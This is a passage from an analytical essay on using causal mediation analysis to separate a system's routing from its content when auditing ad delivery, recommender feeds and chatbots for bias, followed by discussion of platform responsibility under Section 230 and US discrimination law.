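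*Proximal Path-Specific Inference* (2026) defines an effect that keeps the confounder at its value under treatment and uses the value the mediator would have had without treatment, given that same confounder. In a campaign, the platform would keep the actual clicks on version B from week 1 and calculate how the system would have routed the advert in week 2 if it had read version A but received the same clicks. This isolates the signal's influence on the later routing from the changes caused by the clicks. In the two-week example, an auditor could report the two separately, as 4 points on the female share from the new signal and 3 points from the system's response to people's reactions.

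## Recommendation feeds and generative systems

An advert exists before the auction determines its audience, so an experimenter can try to give the system one version and show people another. A social media feed, however, is itself the ranking system's selection, so any change in the routing changes what people see. Routing and content can still be separated for a single post. The signal is the version of the post that the ranking system receives, the shown content is the version on the user's screen, and the routing determines who gets the post and how high it appears.

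Suppose a newspaper wants to compare headlines A and B. A platform could create the extra arm by ranking the article with headline B and then displaying headline A. Outsiders could run part of the test with a browser extension that alters the feed after the platform has ranked it. If the newspaper publishes only headline B, the extension could show headline A to a random half of its users. The results would give m(B,A) and m(B,B) for those users, and so the direct effect of the headline under B's routing, at least until the platform starts to learn from their clicks. But outsiders can't measure m(A,A) unless the platform agrees to rank headline A for another random group.

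Most research on feeds addresses the broader question of why people see so much partisan material. Other users and publishers supply it, people choose it, and the recommender may add to it. These sources are hard to separate because they influence one another. *A Unified Causal Framework for Auditing Recommender Systems for Ethical Concerns* (Sharma, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) presents a causal graph in which a recommendation depends on the histories of all users. The user's response depends on the recommendation and on the user's tastes and past viewing, and it becomes part of the data used for the next recommendation. An auditor therefore has to specify whether the audit changes the recommendations, the user's own reactions, or other users' data.

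### Bots that copy a real viewer

Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, tried to separate the recommender's effect from that of the viewer's choices. They picked 125 viewing histories, 93 with a lot of far-right content and 32 centrist, from the desktop browsing records of 87,988 Americans between October 2021 and December 2022.

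For each history, four logged-in bots watched the same first 60 videos, so YouTube had the same information about all four. One bot then watched the real person's next 60 videos. The second always watched the top video in the sidebar, the third picked at random from the sidebar's first 30, and the fourth picked at random from the homepage's first 15.

The bots that followed recommendations watched less partisan videos than the bot that copied the person. The gap was small for centrists and grew with the number of far-right videos in the history. Each extra far-right video among the first 60 widened it by 0.002 to 0.003 on a partisanship scale with a standard deviation of 0.08, so 30 more would widen it by about one standard deviation. Hosseinmardi and colleagues conclude that YouTube's recommender has, if anything, a moderating effect.

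The recommender was running for all four bots, and only the rule for choosing the next video differed. The experiment therefore estimates the effect of one choice rule compared with another after the same history, not a natural or controlled effect of the recommender. The recommender also influenced the person's own choices. If YouTube suggested a far-right video in 2022 and the person clicked on it, the bot replayed that click in 2023, and the study counted it as the person's preference. The result is still good evidence against the claim that people who simply follow YouTube's suggestions end up watching more extreme videos than they otherwise would, at least since YouTube changed its algorithm in 2019.

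A second experiment measured how quickly the recommender responds to a change in what a user watches. Bots watched 30 videos from a far-right history and then switched to a centrist's viewing, while other bots continued with the far-right history. Within about 30 videos, the switchers' sidebar looked like a centrist's, but their homepage still contained a few far-right videos after 90. The outcome is the recommendations, so the comparison gives the total effect of a changed history on the routing. Bots are enough to measure this effect, but measuring how the routing affects attitudes requires people.

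### Re-ranking a feed after the platform has ranked it

In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization* (2024, later published in *Science*), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues used a browser extension to reorder posts on X. A language model picked out posts that expressed antidemocratic attitudes or hostility to the other party. The study lasted ten days, with the feed altered for the last seven, and 1,256 people completed it.

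In one experiment, the extension moved such posts far down the feed, and people saw 91% fewer of them than the control group did. Their feelings towards the other party became 2.1 degrees warmer on a 100-point scale (95% interval 0.2 to 4.1). In a parallel experiment, the extension added such posts, and feelings became 2.5 degrees colder (0.2 to 4.8).

Only the first experiment comes close to holding the supply of posts fixed, because the extension rearranged posts that X had already selected for each participant. In the second, the researchers had no access to X's full stock of posts, so they added hostile posts from other participants' feeds. This changed which posts were available as well as their order.

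Both experiments estimate the effect of replacing X's ranking with the researchers' ranking. This is not a natural effect. A natural indirect effect would compare the rankings that X itself would produce under two signals, but the researchers wrote the second ranking rule. Nor is it a controlled direct effect, which would change the content of posts while fixing their position. A platform considering such a rule would want to know the effect of the replacement, but this effect doesn't show how much hostility X's algorithm had added.

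A larger experiment ran for six months around the 2024 US presidential election. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, randomly assigned 9,386 desktop users of Facebook, X and Reddit to the ordinary feeds or to one of five alternatives. On average, the five alternatives lowered an index of hostility between party supporters by 0.027 standard deviations. They reduced active time by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, but increased it by 0.32 on X.

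The average effect of 0.027 can't be credited to ranking alone, because three of the five alternatives added or replaced posts. One of those three inserted news from 95 sources and reduced the index by 0.044. The remaining two alternatives only reordered posts. One moved up posts with qualities such as compassion and reasoning, and had no statistically significant effect on hostility. The other also moved down insults and outrage, and reduced the index by 0.042.

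Even the two reordering arms probably didn't hold supply fixed for six months, because the platforms could learn from people's reactions to the rearranged feeds. The experiment measures the total effect of installing a new ranker on top of the old one, including that feedback. Stray and colleagues note that it can't show the effect of changing the ranking for everyone on a platform, since authors might then write differently.

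### When the recommender changes what people choose

Separating the recommender from the user is even harder if recommendations change whom people follow. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 4,965 American users to X's algorithmic or chronological feed for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. Switching from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one moved an index of political attitudes 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction (95% interval 0.04 to 0.21), but switching the other way had no detectable effect.

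A likely reason is that the algorithm had led people to follow new accounts, which they kept following afterwards. In the group that started with the chronological feed, 11.7% of those who switched to the algorithm followed a conservative account at the end, compared with 8.0% of those who didn't switch. But the two starting groups had chosen their own feeds, so they may have differed in ways that affected how they responded.

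The main comparison gives the total effect of the algorithm, which adds posts from accounts the user doesn't follow, reorders the rest, and changes later choices. Gauthier and colleagues also collected data that come close to an extra experimental arm. Some participants ran an extension that saved the first 100 posts they would see under each setting. In the saved chronological feeds, the share of posts from conservative accounts was 9.0 percentage points higher for people who had spent seven weeks with the algorithm than for people who had stayed with the chronological setting (95% interval 2.6 to 15.5).

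The comparison holds the ranking rule at "chronological" and changes the list of followed accounts to what it became under the algorithm. It therefore has the form of a natural indirect effect, with follows as the mediator and the make-up of the feed as the outcome. Only 599 people ran the extension at the end, including those who had started with the algorithm, but the comparison still suggests that some of what the YouTube study counted as preference could come from earlier recommendations.

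Zhu, Guo and colleagues (2023) have also tried to split the user's side by calculation, in *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness for Recommender Systems*. They want a recommender to keep the influence race has through cultural tastes but remove its influence through stereotypes. Nobody measures either path directly, so they use a model to infer both from past behaviour and a few recommendations that users reported as unfair. The calculation relies on sequential ignorability, which is doubtful when an earlier recommender helped produce the behaviour.

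### Stored identity and typed words

In a chatbot, the signal is what the service has stored about the user, such as a name, a profile or notes from earlier chats. The shown content is the prompt the user types. The routing is the request's path through the service, including which model answers it, how software rewrites it, and which documents or memories the service looks up. The outcome might be whether the reply is correct.

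The extra arm keeps the typed prompt and changes only the stored identity. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024) reports an early version of this test, which OpenAI ran on its own products. The researchers took the first messages of real chats, including 1.1 million prompts from ChatGPT subscribers, and generated replies as if the user had a different name. A language model then judged whether the difference between two replies reflected a harmful stereotype.

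A chatbot can give different replies to the same person by chance. Suppose half of all replies suggest engineering projects and half suggest teaching projects, regardless of the user's name. If we pair each reply to a man's name with a reply to a woman's name, a quarter of the pairs will match the stereotype and another quarter will reverse it. Eloundou and colleagues therefore subtracted the share of reversed pairs from the share of matching pairs. They also hid from the judging model which name had received which reply, because it otherwise labeled almost any difference harmful.

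Harmful gender stereotypes appeared in fewer than 0.1% of pairs. The rate was higher when users asked for a story, at over 2% for the oldest model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. The researchers found no significant differences in the quality of replies. It made little difference whether ChatGPT got the name from its memory or from instructions the user had written, since the bias scores from the two had a correlation of 0.97. The study tested models from 2023 and 2024. It compares m(B,A) with m(A,A), so, as Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge, it misses any bias that arises because groups write differently or ask about different things.

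In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) tested the effects of both stored identity and wording. They sent 14.8 million prompts about health, salaries and the law to two small open models and to GPT-5.2, then one of OpenAI's most advanced models. Some prompts included a memory line that gave a typically Black or white name, or stated the user's race and gender. Others had no memory line but had been translated into African American Vernacular English by GPT-5 nano. The right answers didn't depend on the user's race or gender.

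Different cues for the same group had different effects. For each prompt, Tonneau and colleagues measured how far each cue shifted the answer from the one given without a cue, then correlated these shifts between cues. The shifts from names and explicit labels correlated at about 0.84, while those from dialect correlated with the other cues' shifts at only about 0.49. With GPT-5.2, some cues made legal answers more favourable to Black users than to white ones, and others made them less favourable.

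Noise probably explains part of the low figure for dialect. Each question appeared with 200 names from each list but in only one dialect translation, so the averages for names are much more precise. The change of direction in the legal answers is harder to attribute to noise if it holds up in repeated runs, but GPT-5.2 had only one run per prompt.

The experiment also shows that the choice of version A matters. With the same kind of cue, the shifts for Black and white users correlated at about 0.98, so most of the variation in shifts from prompt to prompt came from adding a cue at all rather than from the race it indicated. An experimenter who compared a Black user's profile with an empty profile would mix the effect of race with the effect of adding a cue. Fang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Personalization Trap*, found the same problem in a test of 15 models. They put a description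 of the user in the model's memory and asked about the emotions of people in short scenarios that had nothing to do with the user.

| Model | No profile | Advantaged user | Disadvantaged user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 90.9% | 80.1% | 77.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 84.9% | 81.6% | 76.6% |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 84.9% | 64.9% | 62.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 63.6% | 58.7% | 65.6% |

For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, adding any profile lowered the score by at least 10 points, but the gap between advantaged and disadvantaged users was less than 3 points. This gap is the relevant measure of unequal treatment. It favoured advantaged users in six models and disadvantaged users in one, Qwen2.5 7B.

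Invented profiles may differ from the ones that real services build up. *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations* (2025) used real ones, asking people to paste 13 fixed questions into their own ChatGPT accounts and share what ChatGPT had stored about them. But those memories weren't assigned at random, so if two people get different answers, researchers can't easily tell which stored fact was responsible, or whether the difference was due to chance. *ConMem* (2026) instead adds one candidate memory at a time and compares the reply with a control. However, its judging model is told which reply had the memory, which may lead it to report an influence too often, as OpenAI's judge did.

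### One question in four arms

Tonneau and colleagues changed the memory or the dialect but never both, so they didn't measure m(B,B). An invented example shows what all four arms would add. A user asks whether an employer is breaking the law by not paying overtime, and the correct answer is yes. Profile A describes a white user and profile B a Black user. Wording A is Standard American English and wording B is African American Vernacular English.

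The service sends each request to either a stronger or a weaker model. The stronger one answers correctly 90% of the time with wording A and 80% with wording B. The weaker one is correct 70% of the time with A and 50% with B. The profile affects only which model gets the request. The provider runs the question 1,000 times in each arm.

| Arm | Profile | Wording | Sent to the stronger model | Correct answers |
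|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary A | A | A | 900 | 880 |
| Extra | B | A | 800 | 860 |
| Reverse | A | B | 600 | 680 |
| Ordinary B | B | B | 500 | 650 |

The total effect is a loss of 230 correct answers. If the profile changes first, it accounts for 20 of them and the wording for 210. If the wording changes first, it accounts for 200 and the profile for 30. The two splits differ by only 10 answers because the interaction is −10.

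The extra arm and ordinary B have the same profile, but the service sent 800 requests to the stronger model in one and 500 in the other. The router also reads the prompt, so the shown content changes the routing. This violates the condition under which the extra arm gives a natural effect, so the results do not show that routing caused only 20 or 30 of the 230. The same problem arises in advertising when the system classifies the visible picture. It is hard to avoid in a chatbot, because a router normally has to read a question to route it.

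The provider could solve this with a fifth run, in which the router gets profile B and wording B but the chosen model gets profile A and wording A. The stronger and weaker models would then answer 500 requests each, giving 450 + 350 = 800 correct answers. Routing therefore accounts for 80 of the lost correct answers, and the models' different treatment of the two wordings accounts for the other 150. In the reverse order, routing accounts for 120 and the models' treatment for 110. Routing's share is at least a third either way, compared with less than a tenth using the extra arm alone.

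Outsiders can run the four arms by editing their own memory or instructions, but they can't give the router one prompt and the model another. Eloundou and colleagues published a way to imitate ChatGPT's stored instructions through OpenAI's API, which makes large tests practical. These tests may miss steps that exist only in the consumer product, including any router.

### What is easier and what is harder than in advertising

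Chatbots are easier to test because no rival's bid affects the reply and no budget runs out. A researcher can run the same question through every arm many times, and if the outcome is accuracy, no user needs to see the replies. Athey and colleagues add that providers often keep old versions of language models available for a while, so researchers can rerun a saved conversation on the system that produced it. Recommender companies rarely offer access to old versions of their systems.

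The advantage is greatest for a single reply. Eloundou and colleagues explain that they couldn't replay whole chats, because a different first reply might have led the user to write something different next. The clicks that a delivery system learns from during a campaign are likewise reactions to what it has shown. Researchers would need real users, or a model of how users behave, to continue the other version of the chat.

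The wording can also become part of the signal. According to *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026), ChatGPT stores facts that users ask it to remember and facts that it infers. If a user writes in a dialect and the service stores a guess about that user's background, the wording affects the user's later profile. Freezing the memory during a test leaves out this slower effect, just as freezing an advertising model does.

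A deeper problem is that the reply is new content, written after the chatbot reads both the profile and the prompt. The experimenter can distinguish choosing the model from writing the reply if a separate program makes the choice, but not if one model reads everything and decides both what to say and how to say it. In that case, the effects of changing the profile and changing the prompt are still well defined, but they don't correspond to routing and content.

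Treating the whole reply as the mediator doesn't identify which part of the service was responsible for an effect. Suppose the outcome is whether the user claims the unpaid overtime. The stored profile can affect this only through the reply, so its entire effect is indirect. Testing one feature of the reply by itself is difficult too, since replies in simpler language may also be shorter or leave out legal details.

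### Holding a hidden step fixed

When a service works in separate steps, its provider can try to hold one step fixed while changing another. In *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, Mahale (2026) works out what this requires for AI agents, which combine model calls, searches and the use of other software. Mahale hasn't tested the method on a live service, but a small artificial example shows two problems.

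In the example, a search returns 0 or 1 with equal probability. A later step copies that number 90% of the time and reverses it otherwise, and the output is the average of the two numbers. If both numbers are 1 in the original run, the output is 1. Redrawing the search result while keeping the later step's random draw, so it still copies, lowers the expected output by 0.5. Half of this drop is direct and half comes through the later step.

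To measure the direct effect, the experimenter keeps the later step's output at 1 even when the search returns 0. The system would produce that combination only 10% of the time, so the estimate depends on a situation that rarely occurs. The same could happen in a chatbot if an experimenter kept the documents retrieved for one prompt while giving the model a very different prompt.

Direct and indirect effects can also cancel. In the one run in ten where the later step reverses the search result, the two numbers average 0.5 whatever the search returns, so the total effect of the search is exactly zero even though its direct effect is not. A provider who saw that zero in the record of a single decision might wrongly conclude that the search had played no part.

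Using new random draws for the later steps does not solve the problem, because a step with no influence can then appear to matter. Mahale adds to the example a first step that influences nothing. Rerunning that step and everything after it with new draws changes the result by as much, on average, as rerunning the search. A provider therefore needs to record the random draws as well as each step's output. Even then, it is difficult to keep the draws the same once a changed step leads the model to write a different text.

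### Mediation inside a neural network

AI researchers also use natural direct and indirect effects to study the inside of a single model. *Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models* (2025) equates this kind of mediation analysis with activation patching, in which researchers copy an internal value from a model's run on one prompt into its run on another. *Statistical Methods in Generative AI* (2025) also defines the two effects with an internal activation as the mediator.

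In an example from *Multi-component Causal Tracing in Large Language Models* (2026), a sentence about a technician ends in "she" or "he", and the possible mediators are the model's attention heads and neurons. Researchers can easily produce the mixed outcome here because they can set the internal value directly. This shows them which components carry an effect within the network. But an attention head could carry information about race from a stored name or the prompt's dialect, so finding that head wouldn't show which of the two changed the answer. It also wouldn't reveal anything about a router that had picked the model beforehand.

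*Causal Bias Detection in Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) uses direct and indirect effects to compare a model's picture of society with real data. In the real data, members of minorities were 3.8 percentage points less likely to use marijuana monthly than similar members of the majority, a direct effect of −3.8 points. The researchers then replaced the real relationships, one at a time, with those implied by Google's model Gemma. The direct effect was +4.3 points at one stage and −1.0 once all of them had been replaced, with a margin of error of 8.3 for the final figure. This analysis can reveal stereotypes in what a model generates about people, but it doesn't test whether a chatbot gives a Black user a worse answer than a white user who asks the same question.

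## From a measured effect to responsibility for harm

After correctly separating routing from content, an experimenter will usually want to say who is responsible for each. Pal and Susarla do this in a single sentence, calling the natural indirect effect "by construction, the platform's contribution to differential exposure". They add that in housing, credit and employment, this effect carries a regulatory risk that the effect of the content does not.

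Written out in full, the argument has four premises:

1. The natural indirect effect is the change in the outcome that comes through routing.
2. That change explains the inequality that people complain about.
3. Whatever comes through routing is the platform's doing.
4. The inequality harms or wrongs someone.

The conclusion is that the platform is responsible for that much of the harm. The first premise is true by definition, but the other three can be false even if the measurement is perfect.

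### The gap that was there before the change

In Pal and Susarla's campaign on Meta, women received 34.49% of the ordinary advert's impressions. The hidden phrase raised that share by an estimated 2.07 points, an effect they couldn't distinguish from zero. Taken at face value, the estimate means that the platform's "contribution" moved the audience closer to an even split. An objection that few women saw the job advert would be about the 34.49%, which no arm of the experiment explains.

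The effect can be zero even when the gap is large. Suppose a system sends a job advert to an audience that is 30% female whatever the wording. The total, direct and indirect effects of changing the wording are then all zero. An auditor who equated the indirect effect with the platform's contribution would clear the system, although it might be steering every version of the advert towards men.

An auditor needs a comparison to explain a gap. *Discrimination through optimization* claimed skew only when two adverts ran at the same time, with the same target audience, and reached different mixes of people. An uneven audience for one advert wasn't enough, because groups may differ in how many of their members use Facebook and at what times. The comparison shows that the system treated the two adverts differently, but not which had the fairer audience.

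Another possible benchmark is the population of eligible users. If women made 45% of the eligible visits to Facebook during Pal and Susarla's campaign, the ordinary advert fell more than 10 points short of this benchmark, but if they made 35%, there was almost no shortfall. The results from the three arms would be the same in both cases.

More data from the same design wouldn't help, because all three arms use the same delivery rule. The natural indirect effect compares the routing this rule produces from two different signals. It doesn't compare the rule, which the platform chose, with any alternative. Measuring the rule's effect on the ordinary advert requires changing the rule and keeping the advert the same. Imana, Shen and colleagues came close to this when they falsely labelled ordinary adverts as housing adverts, which made Meta apply its correction for race and gender.

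### Prices, budgets and predictions

An auction combines the platform's predictions with rivals' bids, and those predictions depend on users' past behavior. The third premise omits these influences by treating routing as something the platform does alone.

Lambrecht and Tucker (2018), in *Algorithmic Bias?*, argued that competing advertisers' bids can produce an unintended gender gap in who sees an advert. They ran a Facebook advert for careers in science, technology, engineering and maths in 191 countries, targeting both men and women. Facebook showed it to over 20% more men than women, and the gap was widest among people aged 25 to 54.

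Lambrecht and Tucker attributed the gap to price. Advertisers pay more to reach women, probably because women make more household purchases, and the premium was especially large at the ages where the gap was widest. A system that selects for cheap views will therefore show the advert to more men. There was little support for the explanation that the system had learned that women were less interested, since women who saw the advert clicked on it more often than men did (0.167% against 0.131%), and women were at least as active on Facebook. There was also little support for the explanation that the system had absorbed local prejudice, since the gap was not clearly related to women's education, employment or legal equality in each country.

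The evidence against the other two explanations is weaker than it looks. If women cost more to reach, the advert wins an auction for a woman only when the system predicts she is unusually likely to click. The women who see it will then click more than the men, even if men and women are equally interested on average. The test for local prejudice was imprecise. Lambrecht and Tucker had figures on women's employment for only 80 countries, and they counted the rest as not above the median. Their estimate is compatible with the gap being almost twice as large in countries where many women work as in the others.

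According to Scientific American's *Science Career Ads Are Disproportionately Seen by Men*, reaching women cost only a tiny fraction of a cent more than reaching men, when a click from either cost about 12 cents. Tucker replied that such differences can add up, which is plausible because a system that always takes the cheaper view can respond strongly to a small difference. But Lambrecht and Tucker didn't randomise anything about delivery, so they couldn't measure how much of the gap came from price.

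An experiment in *Discrimination through optimization* gives better evidence that an advertiser's budget affects who sees an advert. The researchers ran the same advert with daily budgets of $1, $2, $5, $10, $20 and $50. The audience ranged from over 55% men at the lowest budgets to under 45% men at the highest. The correlation between budget and the share of men was −0.88 when all US users were eligible, and −0.73 in audiences built from random phone numbers. An advertiser with a small budget apparently loses the auctions for the more expensive users, who are more often women.

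Let version A be the $1 campaign and version B the $50 campaign. The words and picture are the same in both, so changing from A to B affects who sees the advert only through routing. The third premise would attribute this effect to the platform, although the advertiser chose the budget and other advertisers bid up the price of reaching women.

But prices can't explain everything. The same researchers advertised eleven kinds of job at the same time, to the same people and with the same budget, so all the adverts faced the same rivals. Yet the adverts for lumber jobs reached an audience that was over 90% male, and those for janitors reached one that was over 65% female. The audiences should have been similar if the system had ignored the adverts' content, so it must have responded to the adverts themselves or to how people reacted to them.

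The rivals still matter, even though both versions face the same ones. Suppose the system scores version A at 20 cents and version B at 26 cents for a certain group of women.

| Best rival's score | Do these women see A? | Do they see B? | Effect of the new signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 cents | Yes | Yes | None |
| 23 cents | No | Yes | They now see the job |
| 30 cents | No | No | None |

The platform's prediction is the same in each row, but it has an effect only when the best rival's score falls between 20 and 26 cents. The effect in the middle row depends on both the prediction and the rival's bid. Dividing it between them raises the same problem as dividing an interaction between routing and content, where each one's share depends on which changes first.

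The advertiser is also part of the cause. In the extra arm, someone on the advertiser's side put the phrase aimed at women into the metadata. The audience would have stayed the same if the phrase had been left out or the system had ignored it. The indirect effect includes the advertiser's choice of what the system reads, although Pal and Susarla are right that it excludes the advertiser's choice of what people see.

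Users contribute too, because what the system shows one person depends on everyone's past behaviour, as in the causal graph of Sharma and colleagues. A woman may miss a job advert because other women ignored similar ones. Some of those women may have ignored them because earlier recommendations led them to expect nothing of interest, so the platform could be partly responsible for the behaviour it learned from.

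A defender of the third premise can reply that the platform runs the whole mechanism. Meta decides that job adverts must compete with shampoo adverts, and it writes the rule that uses bids to determine who sees each advert. *Discrimination through optimization* lists several alternatives, such as showing job adverts to a random sample of the target audience or moving them to a separate listings page. Advertisers have fewer options. When Lambrecht and Tucker tried to even out their audience with separate campaigns for men and women, the platform rejected the adverts because US law prohibits aiming job adverts at one gender.

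This is a good argument for holding platforms responsible, but it relies on what the platform controls and could change, not on the size of the natural indirect effect. The relevant measurement would compare the existing rule with a practical alternative, including the alternative's downsides for advertisers and users.

### From exposure to harm

*Discrimination through optimization* does not claim that skew is wrong in itself. It says that a cosmetics advert with a mostly female audience might reinforce stereotypes but is unlikely to break any law, whereas skewed delivery of job and housing adverts is potentially discriminatory. Which group is worse off also depends on what the advert offers. Lambrecht and Tucker mention predatory loans, which leave the people who see the advert worse off than those who don't.

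Even for a job advert, a difference in exposure is several steps away from a difference in income. In Lambrecht and Tucker's campaign, women received about 548,000 fewer impressions than men. If women had received as many as men and clicked at the same rate as before, the careers website would have had about 970 more visits. That estimate is probably too high, because the additional women would have been less likely to click than those the system had already picked. Nobody tracked the visitors afterwards, so we don't know whether any of them changed career.

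For a real vacancy, an auditor would want to know how many of the women who missed the advert would have applied if they had seen it, and how many of those would have got the job. Some would have heard about the vacancy elsewhere. The auditor would also have to count the people who saw the advert in their place, because with a fixed budget and a fixed number of vacancies, an advert or job that one person misses often goes to someone else. This requires following people beyond the click, preferably in an experiment that changes the delivery rule, but it doesn't require separating routing from content.

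This kind of harm is easy to miss. A reader can buy a different magazine to see adverts aimed at other people, but a Facebook user can't easily find out which adverts the system has withheld. *Discrimination through optimization* gives the example of a user whom Facebook has classified as uninterested in lumber work. An employer may be trying to reach that user, and neither will know that the system has prevented it. A lack of complaints is therefore weak evidence that nobody was harmed.

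Unequal exposure can also be wrong even when it causes no measurable loss. If a shop turns away customers because of their race, most people would say it has wronged them, even if the shop next door sells the same goods at the same price. On this view, an auditor doesn't have to trace lost wages, but does have to show that the system treated people differently for an unacceptable reason.

### Which path is suspect

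In an employment case, the unacceptable reason usually lies on the direct path. Robins and colleagues repeat a passage that Pearl cites from *Carson v. Bethlehem Steel*, decided by a US appeals court in 1996. Under that passage, the question is whether the employer would have acted the same way if the employee had been of a different race, age or sex "and everything else had been the same". The treatment is the protected trait, and the mediator is something the employer is allowed to consider, such as qualifications. Robins and colleagues conclude that discrimination has taken place if the pure direct effect isn't zero.

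In Pal and Susarla's design, the direct path carries the effect of the advertiser's words, while the indirect path raises questions about the platform. Whether a direct or indirect effect is suspect therefore depends on what the treatment is and who controls the mediator.

The two analyses can also give different answers about the same system. Suppose a platform shows a job to 60% of people who often click on technical posts and to 20% of everyone else, without using gender. Half of men and a quarter of women often click on such posts. The job reaches 40% of men and 30% of women.

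Under the test from *Carson*, the direct effect of gender is zero, because the system would treat a woman the same way if her recorded gender changed and her click history stayed the same. The whole 10-point gap runs through click history. But from the advertiser's point of view, the whole gap comes from routing, because everyone would have seen the same advert. Both analyses are correct, so delivery produced all of the inequality without directly discriminating by gender.

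An average effect of zero wouldn't settle even the question in *Carson*, because a system could favour men in some cases and women in others. An employee who lost a promotion because of her sex has a complaint even if another woman gained one for the same reason.

### Fair and unfair paths

Click history is neither a qualification nor a protected trait, so someone has to decide whether a system may use it. The strictest position allows no influence from the trait at all. In *Counterfactual Fairness* (2017), Kusner, Loftus and colleagues call a decision fair if it would have been the same had the person belonged to a different group and everything affected by group membership had changed accordingly. The system in the example fails this test if gender affects what people click on.

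Path-specific fairness is less strict. Nabi and Shpitser, in *Fair Inference on Outcomes* (2018), define discrimination as the effect of a trait only along paths that someone has judged unacceptable. Zhu and colleagues take this approach when they let a recommender reflect cultural taste but not racial stereotypes. They adopt what they call the sceptical view, taken from Kilbertus and colleagues, which presumes that every path from a sensitive trait is discriminatory unless an acceptable mediator justifies it. They also count over-exposure by an earlier recommender as unfair, so the platform must show that a click history reflects taste.

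The approach is attractive mainly because it can distinguish cases that look the same in the totals. Zhu and colleagues cite the University of California at Berkeley, where women had a lower admission rate because they tended to apply to departments that were harder to get into. They argue that admitting more women to equalise the rates might be unfair to men.

But that conclusion assumes the path through choice of department is acceptable. Someone who thinks schools had discouraged girls from applying to the departments that were easier to get into would judge the same path unfair. No admissions data can settle this, since the disagreement is about what universities should be expected to correct. A platform allowed to choose which mediators are acceptable could justify almost any gap.

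Click history is a further problem because it can carry both acceptable and unacceptable influences. A man may click on technical posts both because he likes them and because the system used to show him more of them. Zhu and colleagues' model can separate these influences only if sequential ignorability holds, which is doubtful here.

The legal scholar Issa Kohler-Hausmann raised a more basic objection in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking About Detecting Racial Discrimination* (2019). She argues that we can't switch a person's race while keeping everything else the same, because being Black in America partly consists of the social position that the comparison holds fixed. This objection has little force against an experiment on adverts, where the experimenter can switch the wording, but only because such an experiment measures the effect of wording rather than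 race.

Another objection is that fairness constraints can lead to worse policies. Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues, in *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (2022), proved that when a policy meets any of several causal definitions of fairness, there is almost always an alternative that everyone who values both academic preparation and diversity would prefer. Under one prominent definition, a college would have to admit all applicants with the same probability. This counts against requiring every decision to satisfy a causal definition, but much less against using path-specific effects to find out where a gap comes from.

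### Section 230 and the design of a service

American courts usually consider a platform's role when deciding whether it is immune from liability. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, passed in 1996, prevents courts from treating a platform as the publisher of information someone else provided. A platform loses this protection for information it helped to create or develop.

The leading test comes from *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), in which the Ninth Circuit held that a site helps to develop content if it contributes materially to what makes the content unlawful. The site required people looking for housemates to state their sex and whether they had children, and it used the answers to filter listings. It lost immunity for those features but kept it for a box in which users could write whatever they liked. Losing immunity doesn't by itself make a platform liable,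 and the site won in the end because the same court ruled in 2012 that fair housing law didn't cover the choice of a housemate.

Facebook once argued in court that its advertisers were "wholly responsible for deciding where, how, and when to publish their ads". *Discrimination through optimization* called this claim misleading, based on its delivery experiments, and noted that courts had not yet directly considered how ad delivery affected immunity under Section 230. A California appeals court addressed the issue in *Liapes v. Facebook* (2023), in which a 48-year-old woman alleged that Facebook's targeting tools and delivery algorithm had kept insurance adverts from her because of her age and sex. The court held that Section 230 didn't bar the case at that stage and allowed it to proceed.

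An extra arm could provide useful evidence in such a case. If the audience changes while the words on the screen stay the same, the advertiser's visible words can't have caused the change. But material contribution depends on the kind of thing a platform did, and a court doesn't have to find that routing caused a third or five sixths of the result. The platform could also reply that it merely processed a signal the advertiser supplied.

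In other cases, courts have separated the design of a service from the content it carries. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), parents whose sons had died in a high-speed car crash sued over a Snapchat filter that displayed the user's speed. The Ninth Circuit allowed the claim because it concerned the design of the app and didn't depend on what anyone else had posted. The court didn't need to separate routing from content, since the alleged defect didn't involve routing.

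Recommendations are a harder case, and appeals courts have disagreed about them. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), a ten-year-old girl had died after attempting a choking challenge that appeared in her recommended videos. The Third Circuit held that the recommendations were TikTok's own speech, which Section 230 doesn't protect. In *M.P. v. Meta* (2025), the Fourth Circuit rejected a claim that Facebook's algorithm had helped radicalise the man who murdered nine people at a church in Charleston. It reasoned that arranging other people's posts is part of publishing them.

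Suppose an experiment had shown exactly how many more people saw a harmful video because of the ranking. The Third Circuit's reasoning would treat that increase as an effect of TikTok's own speech, while the Fourth Circuit's would treat it as an effect of publishing, which is immune from liability. The experiment also could not divide responsibility for a death that required both the video and the recommendation, because all of that harm comes from the interaction between the two.

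### American discrimination law and the Meta settlement

If immunity doesn't bar a claim, the claimant still has to prove discrimination. Lambrecht and Tucker explain the two main forms in employment law. Disparate treatment means treating someone differently because of a protected trait. Disparate impact, which requires no intent, means using a practice that looks neutral but has a particularly negative effect on a protected group.

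For disparate treatment, the relevant question is close to the one in *Carson*. To answer it, an experimenter would have to change the user's recorded sex or race and see whether delivery changed. Splitting the effect of a headline doesn't answer it, because that experiment changes the advert instead.

Disparate impact law comes closer to requiring decomposition. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act generally requires a claimant to show which employment practice caused the disparity. But if the parts of a decision process "are not capable of separation for analysis", a court may treat the whole process as one practice. A platform that could run its auction twice for each user, or hold rivals' bids fixed, would find it hard to argue that nobody can separate the parts. An outsider who can't do either might rely on the exception. The useful split here would be among the components of delivery,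 such as predictions and prices, but the natural indirect effect combines them.

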